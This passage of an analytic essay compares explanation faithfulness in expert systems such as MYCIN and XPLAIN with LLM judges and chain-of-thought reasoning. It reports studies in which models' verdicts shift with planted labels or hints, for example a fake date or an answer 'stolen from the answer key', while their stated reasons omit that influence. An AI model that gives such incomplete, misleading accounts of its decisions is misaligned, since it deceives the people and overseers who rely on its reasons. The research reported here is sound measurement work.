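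Such a trace is faithful to the rules because MYCIN generated it from the same rules that it ran. The builders wrote every rule from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template with blanks. MYCIN explained a rule by filling in these templates, so if someone edited the rule, the explanation changed too. Shortliffe prints a version of Rule 037 that requires an aerobic organism and does not mention hospitals, and a copy of MYCIN with that version would have printed those conditions instead. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) contrasts this method with "canned text", sentences that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of a program. Canned text may no longer match the program if the programmer changes the code and forgets to update the sentences.

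The guarantee covers the rules and the facts they used, but not everything that shaped a consultation. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was only the order in which people had entered them. If the program asked about alcoholism before steroids, the reason was often that the alcoholism rule had a lower number, but MYCIN could not tell the doctor that. Some rules also included conditions for convenience. One rule about alcoholic patients first checked that the patient was over 17, so that the program would not ask whether a small child drank. The printed rule listed age beside alcoholism as though both were medical evidence.

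Even so, a trace could show a doctor what MYCIN would conclude from her answer. In another consultation, which Clancey reproduces, MYCIN asks whether a patient called J. Smith is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The term is vague, and Clancey calls it a label for a poorly understood pattern. Typing WHY three times shows what will follow from a "no". MYCIN will conclude with certainty 1.0 that Smith is not immunosuppressed, and then, with the same certainty, that he has not received steroids. It will therefore not apply the rule that gives *E. coli* a certainty of .4. If Smith does take steroids but looks robust, and the doctor is about to answer "no", the trace shows her that her answer would lead MYCIN to a false conclusion about his medication.

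### Ratings by outside specialists

None of this shows that MYCIN gave good advice. The best-known test of that is *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, published by Yu, Fagan and colleagues in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections, from hospital records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student each received a summary of every case up to the point of treatment and prescribed a treatment. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

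Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, wrote their own prescription for each case. They then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Yu and colleagues counted the first two ratings as acceptance. The specialists did not know who had written which prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

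| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases accepted by at least five of the eight evaluators (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
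| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, so MYCIN was almost ten points ahead of their average but only two ratings ahead of the best of them. A statistical test showed that the ten prescribers did not all do equally well. The student's low score may account for much of the difference, and the test does not establish that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists.

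The last column of the table judges decisions by a clear standard, since laboratories eventually identified the organism and the prescribed drugs either worked against it or did not. MYCIN missed nothing, and neither did three of the faculty members or the doctors who had treated the patients. The treating doctors avoided misses by giving several broad-spectrum drugs at once. They prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Giving more drugs makes a doctor less likely to miss a bacterium, but it exposes patients to side effects and new infections. How much of that risk is worth taking is a fuzzier question that laboratory results cannot settle.

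The MYCIN project counted the program's advice as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if the experts all turned out to be mistaken. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on the project's tests of MYCIN, explains why. Suppose MYCIN recommends drugs against the four most likely bacteria, and the patient turns out to have a fifth that no expert expected. It would be odd to call the advice wrong. Patient outcomes are also an unreliable test, because some patients die after the best available treatment and others recover after bad treatment.

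The experts did not agree much with one another. A later analysis of the same ratings found that two evaluators gave the same verdict on a prescription, acceptable or not, only 59% of the time. The eight evaluators accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, and two people who ticked "acceptable" at random at that rate would have agreed about 50% of the time. So 65% approval was close to the most anyone could have received, because specialists who disagree this often cannot all accept the same prescription. When the analysis scored the evaluators' own prescriptions using the other evaluators' ratings, the evaluators averaged about 70%. Half of them scored higher than every original prescriber, including MYCIN.

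In two earlier evaluations on blood infections, MYCIN had scored about 75%. That score counted the cases in which a majority of experts approved, so it should be compared with the meningitis test's 70%, not its 65%. In the first evaluation, five Stanford faculty members and fellows read printouts of 15 consultations and complained that they could get no feel for the patients. The second used 15 patients' charts and ten evaluators, half of them from outside Stanford, and some took more than a year to return their forms. In both, the evaluators knew that they were judging a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Neither evaluation included human prescribers for comparison, so the project's members could not tell whether 75% was good. They had hoped for 90%, but in the later meningitis test the Stanford specialists themselves fell far short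 of that.

The blinded test improved on the earlier ones by showing evaluators only the prescriptions. Yu and colleagues put these into a standard format because a page of numbered rules would have revealed which came from MYCIN. The evaluators therefore never saw a justification, and Yu and colleagues list MYCIN's ability to justify its advice separately from the ability they tested. Moor had thought that a doctor would judge a program like MYCIN largely by its reasons. The evaluation instead used expert votes to build a decision record.

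In one of the ten cases, MYCIN prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis, as had four of the eight evaluators. The other four rated penicillin alone as not acceptable and wanted to add a second drug, chloramphenicol, until the laboratory had identified the organism. The votes could not settle which side was right, so someone would have to compare their reasons to find out.

### What a rule leaves out

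A doctor who doubted the penicillin could have typed HOW to read the rules behind it, but MYCIN could not have printed any reason to believe those rules.

Clancey discovered how much MYCIN's rules left out when he built GUIDON, a program meant to use them to teach medical students. One rule reads, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." A student can follow this rule without knowing the reason for it, which is that tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN contains neither the chemistry nor the fact that people mind having dark teeth. Clancey concluded that the justifications of MYCIN's rules "lie outside of the rule base".

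Clancey distinguishes four kinds of rule by how they are justified, and the explanation a student needs depends on the kind. An identification rule relies on the known properties of a class, such as the stain and shape that point to an organism's genus. A world fact rule relies on common knowledge, such as that male patients are not pregnant. A domain fact rule follows from a medical definition. For example, a patient who swallowed a drug that the gut absorbs poorly did not receive it adequately. For these three kinds, it is usually enough to state the property, fact or definition. The fourth kind, the causal rule, depends on a process in the body, as the tetracycline rule does. A good justification has to describe that process, and a student can always ask for more detail. Clancey notes that the explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are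 satisfied long before that, once they hear that the drug can blacken teeth, because they already understand why people dislike black teeth.

Doctors did not always explain their rules better than MYCIN did. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, very often they could not. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. Clancey does not regard this as a failing. Tetracycline, for example, affects growing teeth the same way in every child, so a busy doctor need not think it through each time.

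A faithful account of a decision may therefore omit what makes the decision right. The doctor withholds tetracycline because the patient is seven, and so does MYCIN. The drug's effect on the teeth justifies the rule, but the doctor need not have thought of it, and it played no part in MYCIN's calculation. "The patient is under 8" is the reason both acted on, and it is a sound one given the rule, but a reader has to look elsewhere to learn whether the rule itself is sound.

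Knowing the reason for a rule hardly matters in an ordinary case. But suppose a seven-year-old has a dangerous infection that no other available drug can treat. Someone who knows that the rule against tetracycline exists to prevent discoloured teeth will give the drug, because discoloured teeth are better than death. Someone who knows only the rule cannot tell whether this is an exception or whether tetracycline would kill the child. Such cases are common under a fuzzy standard, so a grader or doctor who can only cite rules will often have little to offer when people most want a justification.

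A rule can also have a convincing justification that is false. Medical students used to learn that a low level of glucose in the fluid around the brain points to bacterial meningitis because the bacteria eat the glucose. Researchers have since discredited that explanation, but the rule still holds, and Clancey thinks the explanation is still a good way to remember the rule. A student who uses it to justify a correct diagnosis is wrong about why the diagnosis is correct.

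Clancey later became more doubtful that each rule had one correct justification. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he and his colleagues had thought of justifications as objective records of why a rule was true. He now preferred to call them design rationales, from which later users can learn what was wrong with the previous version of a rule and what the new one is for. He thought that people could give any number of rationalisations for or against the same rule as circumstances changed. This seems right for rules that embody a judgment about acceptable risk, since the judgment may change even though the biology does not. It is less convincing for the tetracycline rule, because whether the drug discolours teeth is a matter of fact.

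### XPLAIN and the missing support

Swartout tried to preserve the missing reasons by having one program write another and record how it did so. His example was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to a poisonous one. An older version, the Digitalis Advisor, generated explanations much as MYCIN did, by turning its code into English. For a patient with too much calcium in the blood, it could report that it had set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75, but not why calcium mattered. When medical students and fellows tried the program in 1979, some of their questions were of this kind, and Swartout had to answer them himself.

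His new system, XPLAIN, started from two separate bodies of knowledge. The first, the domain model, held facts about causes, such as that high calcium and digitalis each make the heart more prone to a dangerous change of rhythm. The second held principles about what to do. One was roughly that a drug's dose should be lower if the patient has a condition that can cause the same dangerous effect as the drug. XPLAIN searched the facts for conditions that fitted this principle and found high calcium and low potassium, among others. It wrote code to handle each condition and stored the steps that had led to that code.

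If a doctor typed "why?" when the finished program asked for the potassium level, the program explained that low potassium and digitalis both increase the same tendency in the heart, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation (a loss of rhythm that is fatal if untreated). It added that it would therefore reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the doctor asked the same about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer that pointed out the analogy with potassium.

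The requirement to supply reasons also exposed a mistake. The Digitalis Advisor had handled myxedema, a thyroid disease, like high calcium, multiplying the dose by 0.67. XPLAIN's principle applied only to conditions whose effects add to those of digitalis, and myxedema is not one of them. Swartout went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. A program should account for this in a different part of the calculation. The older program's trace had accurately shown the faulty step and would have kept printing it for as long as the program was used.

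XPLAIN could justify the direction of a change in dose better than its size. In one of Swartout's examples, the patient's calcium level is 13 and the threshold is 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. The causal facts explain why 0.20 is better than 0.25, but not why it is better than 0.22 or why a patient just below the threshold should get no reduction at all. Swartout acknowledges that XPLAIN got such numbers by prompting the developer. In another example, the program adds up the signs of digitalis poisoning with weights of 4 for highly specific signs, 2 for moderately specific ones and 1 for the rest. It can print this formula on request, but it cannot justify using 4, 2 and 1 instead of 5, 2 and 1.

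Swartout was also willing to give up some faithfulness to make an explanation easier to follow. Teachers often begin with a simplified account and correct it later, and he suggested that a future system might do the same. The latest Digitalis Advisor reduced the dose gradually as potassium fell, but the program could first describe the simpler threshold it used to apply and then explain the difference. This is harmless if the correction follows, but a doctor who stopped reading before the correction would think the program still used the threshold.

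### Arguing from precedents

Some legal programs use no numerical weights. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed in the 1980s, dealt with disputes over trade secrets. It compared a new case with stored precedents along "dimensions", such as how many outsiders had learned the secret or what the owner had done to protect it. Suppose a company told its suppliers about a manufacturing process, and a former employee then took the process to a competitor. For the company, HYPO might cite a precedent in which the owner won although outsiders knew the secret. It would then produce a response for the competitor that distinguished the precedent, perhaps because the outsiders there had promised to keep quiet. Finally, it would look for a reply for the company.

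HYPO's approach suits a fuzzy standard because it shows the reader each side's arguments instead of hiding the conflict in a total. A lawyer can also check the reasons easily by looking up the precedent. But HYPO can argue for either side, so, like the coin-tossing grader's comments, its arguments for one side are weak evidence that this side should win.

CATO, a successor from the 1990s that Vincent Aleven and Ashley designed to teach law students, added something like the support that Clancey had found missing. It linked specific factors to the broader legal issues that made them relevant. A student could then argue that a difference between two cases was unimportant because another fact in the new case served the same purpose. For instance, telling suppliers about a process matters because it suggests that the company did not try to keep the process secret, while strict security inside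 the factory suggests that it did. CATO could set out this argument, but somebody still had to decide whether the security made up for the disclosures to suppliers.

### Fuzzy logic and the source of the numbers

Fuzzy logic takes the opposite approach and assigns numbers even to the meanings of vague words. A membership function gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a word applies to a measurement. If a doctor rates the severity of an illness at 7 out of 10, that rating might count as "high" to degree 0.6 and "medium" to degree 0.4. Rules can then use "high" without a sharp boundary.

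In *fEDM+*, Dyoub and Lisi (2026) apply this to a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses her medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It starts from ratings of the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition. A first set of rules turns these into a level of risk, and a second set turns the risk into an action. Under one rule, the risk is high, with a certainty factor of .9, if the illness is severe and the patient's mental condition is bad.

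As a new feature, the system also reports which ethical principles support the action. Experts have labelled every rule with one or more principles, such as autonomy or beneficence (doing the patient good). When a rule contributes to a decision, the system multiplies the degree to which the rule applies by its certainty factor and adds the result to the score of each of the rule's principles. If the rule about high risk applies to the degree .8, it adds .8 × .9 = .72 to the scores for both beneficence and non-maleficence (avoiding harm).

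Dyoub and Lisi think this makes the moral basis of a decision transparent. The trace of the rules is faithful, as MYCIN's was, but the scores for the principles may not be, because the labels play no part in choosing the action. If an expert replaced every "autonomy" label with "beneficence", the robot would act the same way but give a different moral reason. The labels are closer to canned text, and they are only as accurate as the person who attached them. XPLAIN, by contrast, could not have written the dosing rules without its principles.

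The numbers come from experts, and Dyoub and Lisi list the resulting subjectivity as a limitation of their system. They check the system against the expectations of a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board. In one check, the illness is mild and the patient's mental condition is good, and the advocate expects the robot to accept the refusal with a strength above .70. The system reaches only .64, which is .8 for the patient's condition multiplied by .8 for a rule's certainty factor. Dyoub and Lisi suggest raising the certainty factor to .9, which gives .72 and passes the check.

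This is a reasonable way to make a program agree with an advocate, but the .9 can't then independently support the decision, because it was chosen to produce that decision. In another check, where the risk is about 63%, the system and the clinician recommend trying again at once, while the advocate and the ethics board would wait. The system's output fails all three tests, and the proposed remedy is again to adjust the certainty factors. Dyoub and Lisi define the system as valid if, in every case, its output is close enough to what at least one of the three expects. This allows for honest disagreement, but it also allows the robot to side with the clinician against the other two without telling the patient why the clinician's view should prevail.

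Sometimes nobody needs to defend the exact numbers. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that MYCIN's decisions on the meningitis cases hardly changed when Clancey and a colleague tried a wide range of intervals for its certainty factors. The content of the rules mattered more. If .7 and .9 lead to the same prescription, a doctor has no reason to ask why the rule has .8. Similarly, the exact weight an LLM judge gave to originality against evidence would not matter for an essay that was excellent on both or poor on both.

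When a small change in a number would change the decision, the number needs its own justification. Sometimes a study can provide one. Researchers could compare patients on different doses of digitalis to learn whether 0.8 is a better reduction than 0.9, though someone would first have to decide how to weigh poisoning against a failing heart. No similar study could show how much weight a competent patient's refusal deserves, so the experts who set that number have to give reasons for it. Printing the number cannot supply those reasons.

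## Experiments that change an irrelevant detail and read the stated reasons

MYCIN could print the rules behind its advice, but a language model has no list of rules. What it has learned is spread over billions of numerical weights, and when a user asks for its reasons, it writes new text. To check whether that text gives the reasons that produced the decision, a researcher can start by testing the model's behavior without examining its weights.

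The dean could have run such a test on the professor who recognised a student's name by giving her the same essay twice, under two different names. If the grade changed and both comments discussed only the essay, the name had made a difference and the comments had left it out. This test is hard to run on a professor because she may remember the essay. A language model in a new session has no memory of the first reading, so researchers can repeat the test hundreds of times, changing only the label.

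### How the label swap works

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on two LLM judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. They took 100 pairs of texts from ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and 100 pairs from LitBench, a collection of short stories written in response to prompts. The judge had to pick the better text of each pair and give a brief reason.

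Below the two texts, the researchers added a made-up label for each. In one pair of labels, the first was "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and the second dated the other response to 1950. Other labels attributed the texts to a human author, a human expert, a large language model or an unknown source. The researchers then ran the same pair of texts again with the labels swapped. They turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so that a different verdict on the second run would be due to the labels.

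A year later, the same group extended the test in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), which used six models and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity.

The standard for choosing the better of two stories is fuzzy. The standard for ELI5, which Marioriyad and his co-authors treat as the factual contrast, is only somewhat less so. The model is prompted to choose the answer that is better overall, "considering correctness and clarity", and two correct answers can still differ in clarity.

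Both papers report two rates. The verdict shift rate is the share of pairs in which swapping the labels flips the verdict. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of justifications that mention the label. The 2025 paper counts a mention only if the justification gives the label as a reason for the verdict, while the 2026 paper counts any explicit reference to it.

In an invented example, an LLM judge reads 100 pairs of essays twice, once with the first essay labelled "new" and the second "old", and once with the labels swapped. It picks the first essay both times in 50 pairs and the second both times in 25. In 20 pairs it picks whichever essay is labelled "new", and in 5 it picks whichever is labelled "old". The verdict flips in these last two groups, which total 25 pairs, so the verdict shift rate is 25%.

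The researchers calculated their published figures differently. For each labelling, they found how often the judge picked the first text, then subtracted one percentage from the other. The judge in the example picks the first essay in 70 pairs when it is labelled "new" and in 55 when it is labelled "old", which gives a shift of 15 points rather than 25, because the 5 flips towards "old" cancel 5 of the flips towards "new". The published figures therefore measure a net preference for one label, and the share of verdicts that flipped is at least as large.

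If 10 of this judge's 200 justifications mention a date, the acknowledgment rate is 5%. A judge that mentioned the date in both justifications whenever it made a difference, and only then, would score 25%, because the dates made a difference in 25 of the 100 pairs. An acknowledgment rate is therefore easiest to interpret when it is close to zero.

### What moved the verdicts

In the 2025 study, GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labelled new and 42% when it was labelled old, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini-2.5-Flash shifted by 16 points. On the stories, GPT-4o shifted by 16 points and Gemini by 4.

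Source labels had an effect too. When one story was attributed to a human and the other to a language model, GPT-4o shifted by 16 points towards the human label and Gemini by 22. Marioriyad and colleagues infer that the models favour expert sources most, followed by human, language model and unknown sources. The evidence for the ends of this ranking is thin. The preference for "language model" over "unknown" was only 4 or 5 points, and the researchers never compared "expert" with "human" directly. They compared each with "unknown", using GPT-4o on ELI5, and found shifts of 18 points for "expert" and 7 for "human".

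The justifications in this study credited the winning text with qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness, and none mentioned a label. So when a verdict flipped, the judge praised first one text and then the other, though neither text had changed. Both justifications could be sound, since two decent stories each have merits, but a made-up date had decided the verdict, as the coin does for the coin-tossing grader.

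The 2026 study found larger effects in some of the other models. The table gives its results for the stories. Each cell shows the net shift, in percentage points, towards the first label in its column heading, followed in brackets by the percentage of justifications that mentioned the label.

| Judge | New over old | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0) | 16 (0) | 8 (1.5) |
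| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 (1) | 7 (0) | 19 (3) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 (0) | 45 (1.5) | 35 (6.5) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 (5) | 25 (0) | 74 (13) |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 (0) | 25 (0) | 65 (1.5) |
| Llama3-70B | 14 (0) | 11 (0) | 46 (5.5) |

A small shift might mean only that the label broke ties between stories of similar quality, but that cannot explain Claude-3-Haiku's shift of 71 points. The model picked whichever story had the 2025 label in at least 71 of the 100 pairs, and it never mentioned the date.

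The judges also tended to prefer texts labelled as written by an older author. Claude-3-Haiku shifted by 29 points on the stories and Qwen3-235B by 20, and no justification for a story mentioned age. Gender labels had little effect, between 6 points towards "female" and 4 towards "male", and no justification mentioned them. This suggests little gender bias in these two tasks, although flips in opposite directions could also cancel out to a net figure near zero.

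The results for ethnicity show the opposite problem. On ELI5, Gemma-3-27B mentioned the author's supposed race in 25% of its justifications, but its verdicts shifted by 0 points. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 46%, and its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. Someone reading those justifications would probably overestimate how much race had influenced the judge. A justification that mentions a label is therefore weak evidence that the label affected the verdict.

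On ELI5, Gemma and Qwen also often mentioned the date, in 46% and 57% of their justifications, and still shifted by 37 and 32 points. These justifications are more useful to an auditor than ones that omit the date, for the same reason that the comment "Six pages is too short" was useful to the dean. On the stories, the two models mentioned the date in 0% and 5% of their justifications. Mentions of education labels fell in the same way, from 58% to 6.5% for Gemma and from 76% to 13% for Qwen.

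Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that open-ended tasks make judges more biased and less transparent. Their figures support the claim about transparency better than the claim about bias. Source labels influenced the judges more on the stories than on ELI5, but date labels influenced at least five of the six judges less on the stories.

One possible explanation is that the labels are more relevant to factual answers than to stories. A scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, and a judge that can't check a claim has some reason to trust an expert. A story can be judged from its text alone, so a judge can defensibly cite the date only when assessing factual answers. If this is right, some of the shift on ELI5 may be reasonable, but the judge should still have given the label as a reason in its justification.

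In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal (2026) tested LLM judges on 1,000 summaries, some by language models and some by older programs that extract sentences, using flipped and placebo labels among others. The judges' rankings and explanations both often followed the labels. The way a judge reaches its verdict seems to matter, since a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference made the judges markedly less sensitive to the labels.

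### Hints on questions with right answers

These experiments adapt an older method from research on chains of thought. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models justified the wrong answers step by step and never mentioned the pattern.

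Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025 with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They added hints to exam questions. In the cases where a hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. He used 498 questions from a general exam in 57 subjects and a graduate-level science test, with six kinds of hint that each pointed to a wrong answer. In two of them, the model was told that a Stanford professor favoured the answer or that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In three others, the answer was planted in the question's metadata, described as the one an automatic grader expected, or presented as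 stolen from the answer key. For the sixth, Young moved the wrong answer to position A. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases.

A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the chains of thought and decided whether each had acknowledged the hint. Overall, 69.7% had, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained almost none of this variation. The rate also varied by type of hint, from 79.4% for stolen answers to 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. The last two are most like the hints an LLM judge is likely to meet, such as an "expert" label or a note of the previous grade.

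Young also found that the chain of thought mentioned the hint far more often than the final answer that a user reads. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A final answer is short and leaves out most of the chain, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that anything is suppressing the information. But a student who receives only the final comment would not learn about the hint.

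All three studies used questions with known answers, so they tested models under clear standards. If a model follows a false hint, anyone with the answer key can see the error. But an LLM judge that prefers a story because of its date may still have made a defensible choice, and nobody would notice the date's influence without swapping the labels. A hint also points to a particular answer, whereas a judge has to decide whether a label matters. The percentages therefore do not apply to essay grading, but the general finding does, because the LLM judges in the label-swap studies also gave reasons that left out what had influenced them.

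Fuzzy standards may make the problem worse. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where the model's initial belief about the answer was weak. A model choosing between a B and a B-minus may often start with only a weak belief about which is right.

The newer models in Young's study acknowledged the hints more often than older models from the same family. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's acknowledgment rate was 15 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1's, and Qwen3.5-27B's was 12 points higher than QwQ-32B's. The LLM judges in the label-swap studies date from 2024 and 2025, so a current model might acknowledge more of the labels.

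### Influences that nobody planted

Hints planted in exam questions and made-up dates placed under short stories are unusual, and a model may treat them as information that someone wants it to use. If so, the experiments are weak evidence about ordinary prompts.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked the same question in both directions instead of planting hints. In one case, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro. It answered no, giving as its reason that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered yes. It answered no again, this time giving as its reason that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. It answered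 no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and in 126 of 200 at the second.

The researchers wrote 4,834 such pairs about places, films, books and other things, and tested 15 models. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model scored at least 50 percentage points higher on one version than the other, and if the errors fitted a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that kind. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, had only two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%. These rates are not comparable with the much higher ones in the hint studies, because Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the pairs, while the hint studies divided only by the cases in which a hint had changed the answer.

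The contradictions may arise because rewording a question leads a model to recall different facts, in which case its reasoning could be an accurate report of what it recalled. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they have not ruled this out, but they think it unlikely. This is partly because a model sometimes kept its facts the same on one version of a question and altered them on the other, and partly because they could detect some of the bias inside a model before it began to reason.

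These questions had clear answers, since the researchers discarded any pair in which the same answer to both versions could be consistent, but their method would still work under a fuzzy standard. The dean could ask an LLM judge whether the first essay is better than the second, then ask the reverse in another session. Two noes might mean that the essays are equally good, but two yeses are a contradiction, however fuzzy the standard is. The dean could also check whether the judge's comments change the meaning of a word to suit the answer. In the Ajay River example, Gemini used a precise meaning of "south of" for one answer and called the phrase meaningless for the other. It is far easier to change the meaning of a word like "original" in this way.

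*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for unstated influences on fuzzy decisions. It tested seven language models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions, using an automated method that didn't require researchers to guess each influence in advance. It found effects of gender and race that earlier work had identified by hand, as well as new influences such as the formality of an applicant's writing, proficiency in English and fluency in Spanish. Some of these could be sound reasons. For example, a university that teaches in English has reason to consider an applicant's English, but a rejected applicant would want to know if it affected the decision.

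### Four requirements for a faithful account

An account of a decision can have faults other than omissions. Barez and colleagues list four requirements that a chain of thought should meet before anyone treats it as an explanation.

A reasoning step is causally relevant only if replacing it with its negation would change the model's answer. In one example, a model wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct value of 13 without comment, so the step that produced 16 did not lead to the answer.

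Causal dependence requires the conclusion to depend on the stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues imagine a model adding the sides of a triangle when the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". If the model works through the geometry and then copies 32 from the prompt, its conclusion did not depend on the geometry.

Completeness requires the account to include every factor that was critical to the decision. It need not describe every internal computation.

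Barez and colleagues call reasoning sound if its steps follow the proper standards, such as logic or the law. The professor who overlooked the endnotes and wrote "No sources" meets this requirement because she reasoned correctly from a false belief, but the reason she gave is still unsound. Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't strictly necessary for faithfulness, because a model can itself reason badly, but then describe all four of their requirements as jointly necessary. The first statement seems better, since a model can accurately report bad reasoning.

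A label swap mainly tests whether justifications are complete. When GPT-4o's verdicts shift by 30 points and its justifications never mention the date, the justifications omit something that affected the verdicts. The test doesn't show whether the clarity cited in the justifications had any effect. A high acknowledgment rate wouldn't show this either, since a justification can mention the date even if none of its other reasons affected the verdict.

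### When an omission is not a fabrication

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have concluded too much from unmentioned hints. Any account in ordinary language must compress what happens inside a model, so an omitted hint may show only that the account is incomplete. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose chains of thought omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to the same chains.

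One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. A change shows that the chain affected the answer, but not that it accurately explained why the model gave that answer. In many of the settings tested, the answer changed for more than 20% of the chains that had failed the hint test, and in one setting it changed for 60%.

Another test divides the effect of the hint into two parts. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, and let "old reasoning" and "new reasoning" be the chains of thought it wrote without and with the hint. Averaged over the questions:

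Direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

Indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.10 without the hint. If the researchers add the hint but keep the old reasoning, p rises to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. If they leave out the hint but substitute the new reasoning, p rises to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40. Most of the hint's influence therefore passes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. For hints from a Stanford professor, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three models on every task.

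Something similar could happen to a professor who recognises a student's name and reads more critically because of it. She finds three real faults and lowers the grade because of them. Her comment lists the faults that lowered the grade, so it is better than the comment of a professor who chose the grade first and then looked for a fault to write down. But it still isn't faithful, because it omits the name's effect on how she read.

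This reply is weaker for the LLM judges in the label-swap studies than for a chain of thought, because their prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. Unless a model reasoned before it printed anything, the reason came too late to affect the verdict. As *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) allows, the reason could still accurately describe a decision it played no part in.

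Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer the same question 128 times, to see whether more attempts would make a mention of the hint more likely. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b and below 50% for the other two models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with more attempts as evidence that the hint shapes the reasoning every time but the model only sometimes mentions it. Even a model that mentions the hint in one attempt out of ten has an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and a student gets only one comment, so the 90% figure is less impressive than it looks. For hints in the metadata or in a visual pattern, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention for the small models.

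These measurements are also uncertain. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper to *Lie to Me*, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search classed 74.4% of the chains as faithful. Having a panel of three language models review the chains the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the reasoning relied on the hint, classed 69.7% as faithful. The difference was greatest for the professor's opinion, where the second method found 97.3% and the third 53.9%. A chain can easily mention the professor without presenting her opinion as the reason for the answer.

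Young's figures only weakly support his claim that the ranking of the models is stable across methods. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve by the second method and seventh by the third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in his study and 39% in Anthropic's, a difference he attributes partly to his more explicit hints. Only 36% of the mentions that Zaman and Srivastava's automatic check reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Their main results still held when they repeated two of the tests on chains that did not contain the words of the hint. Label swaps in which no justification mentions the label largely avoid the problem of detecting mentions.

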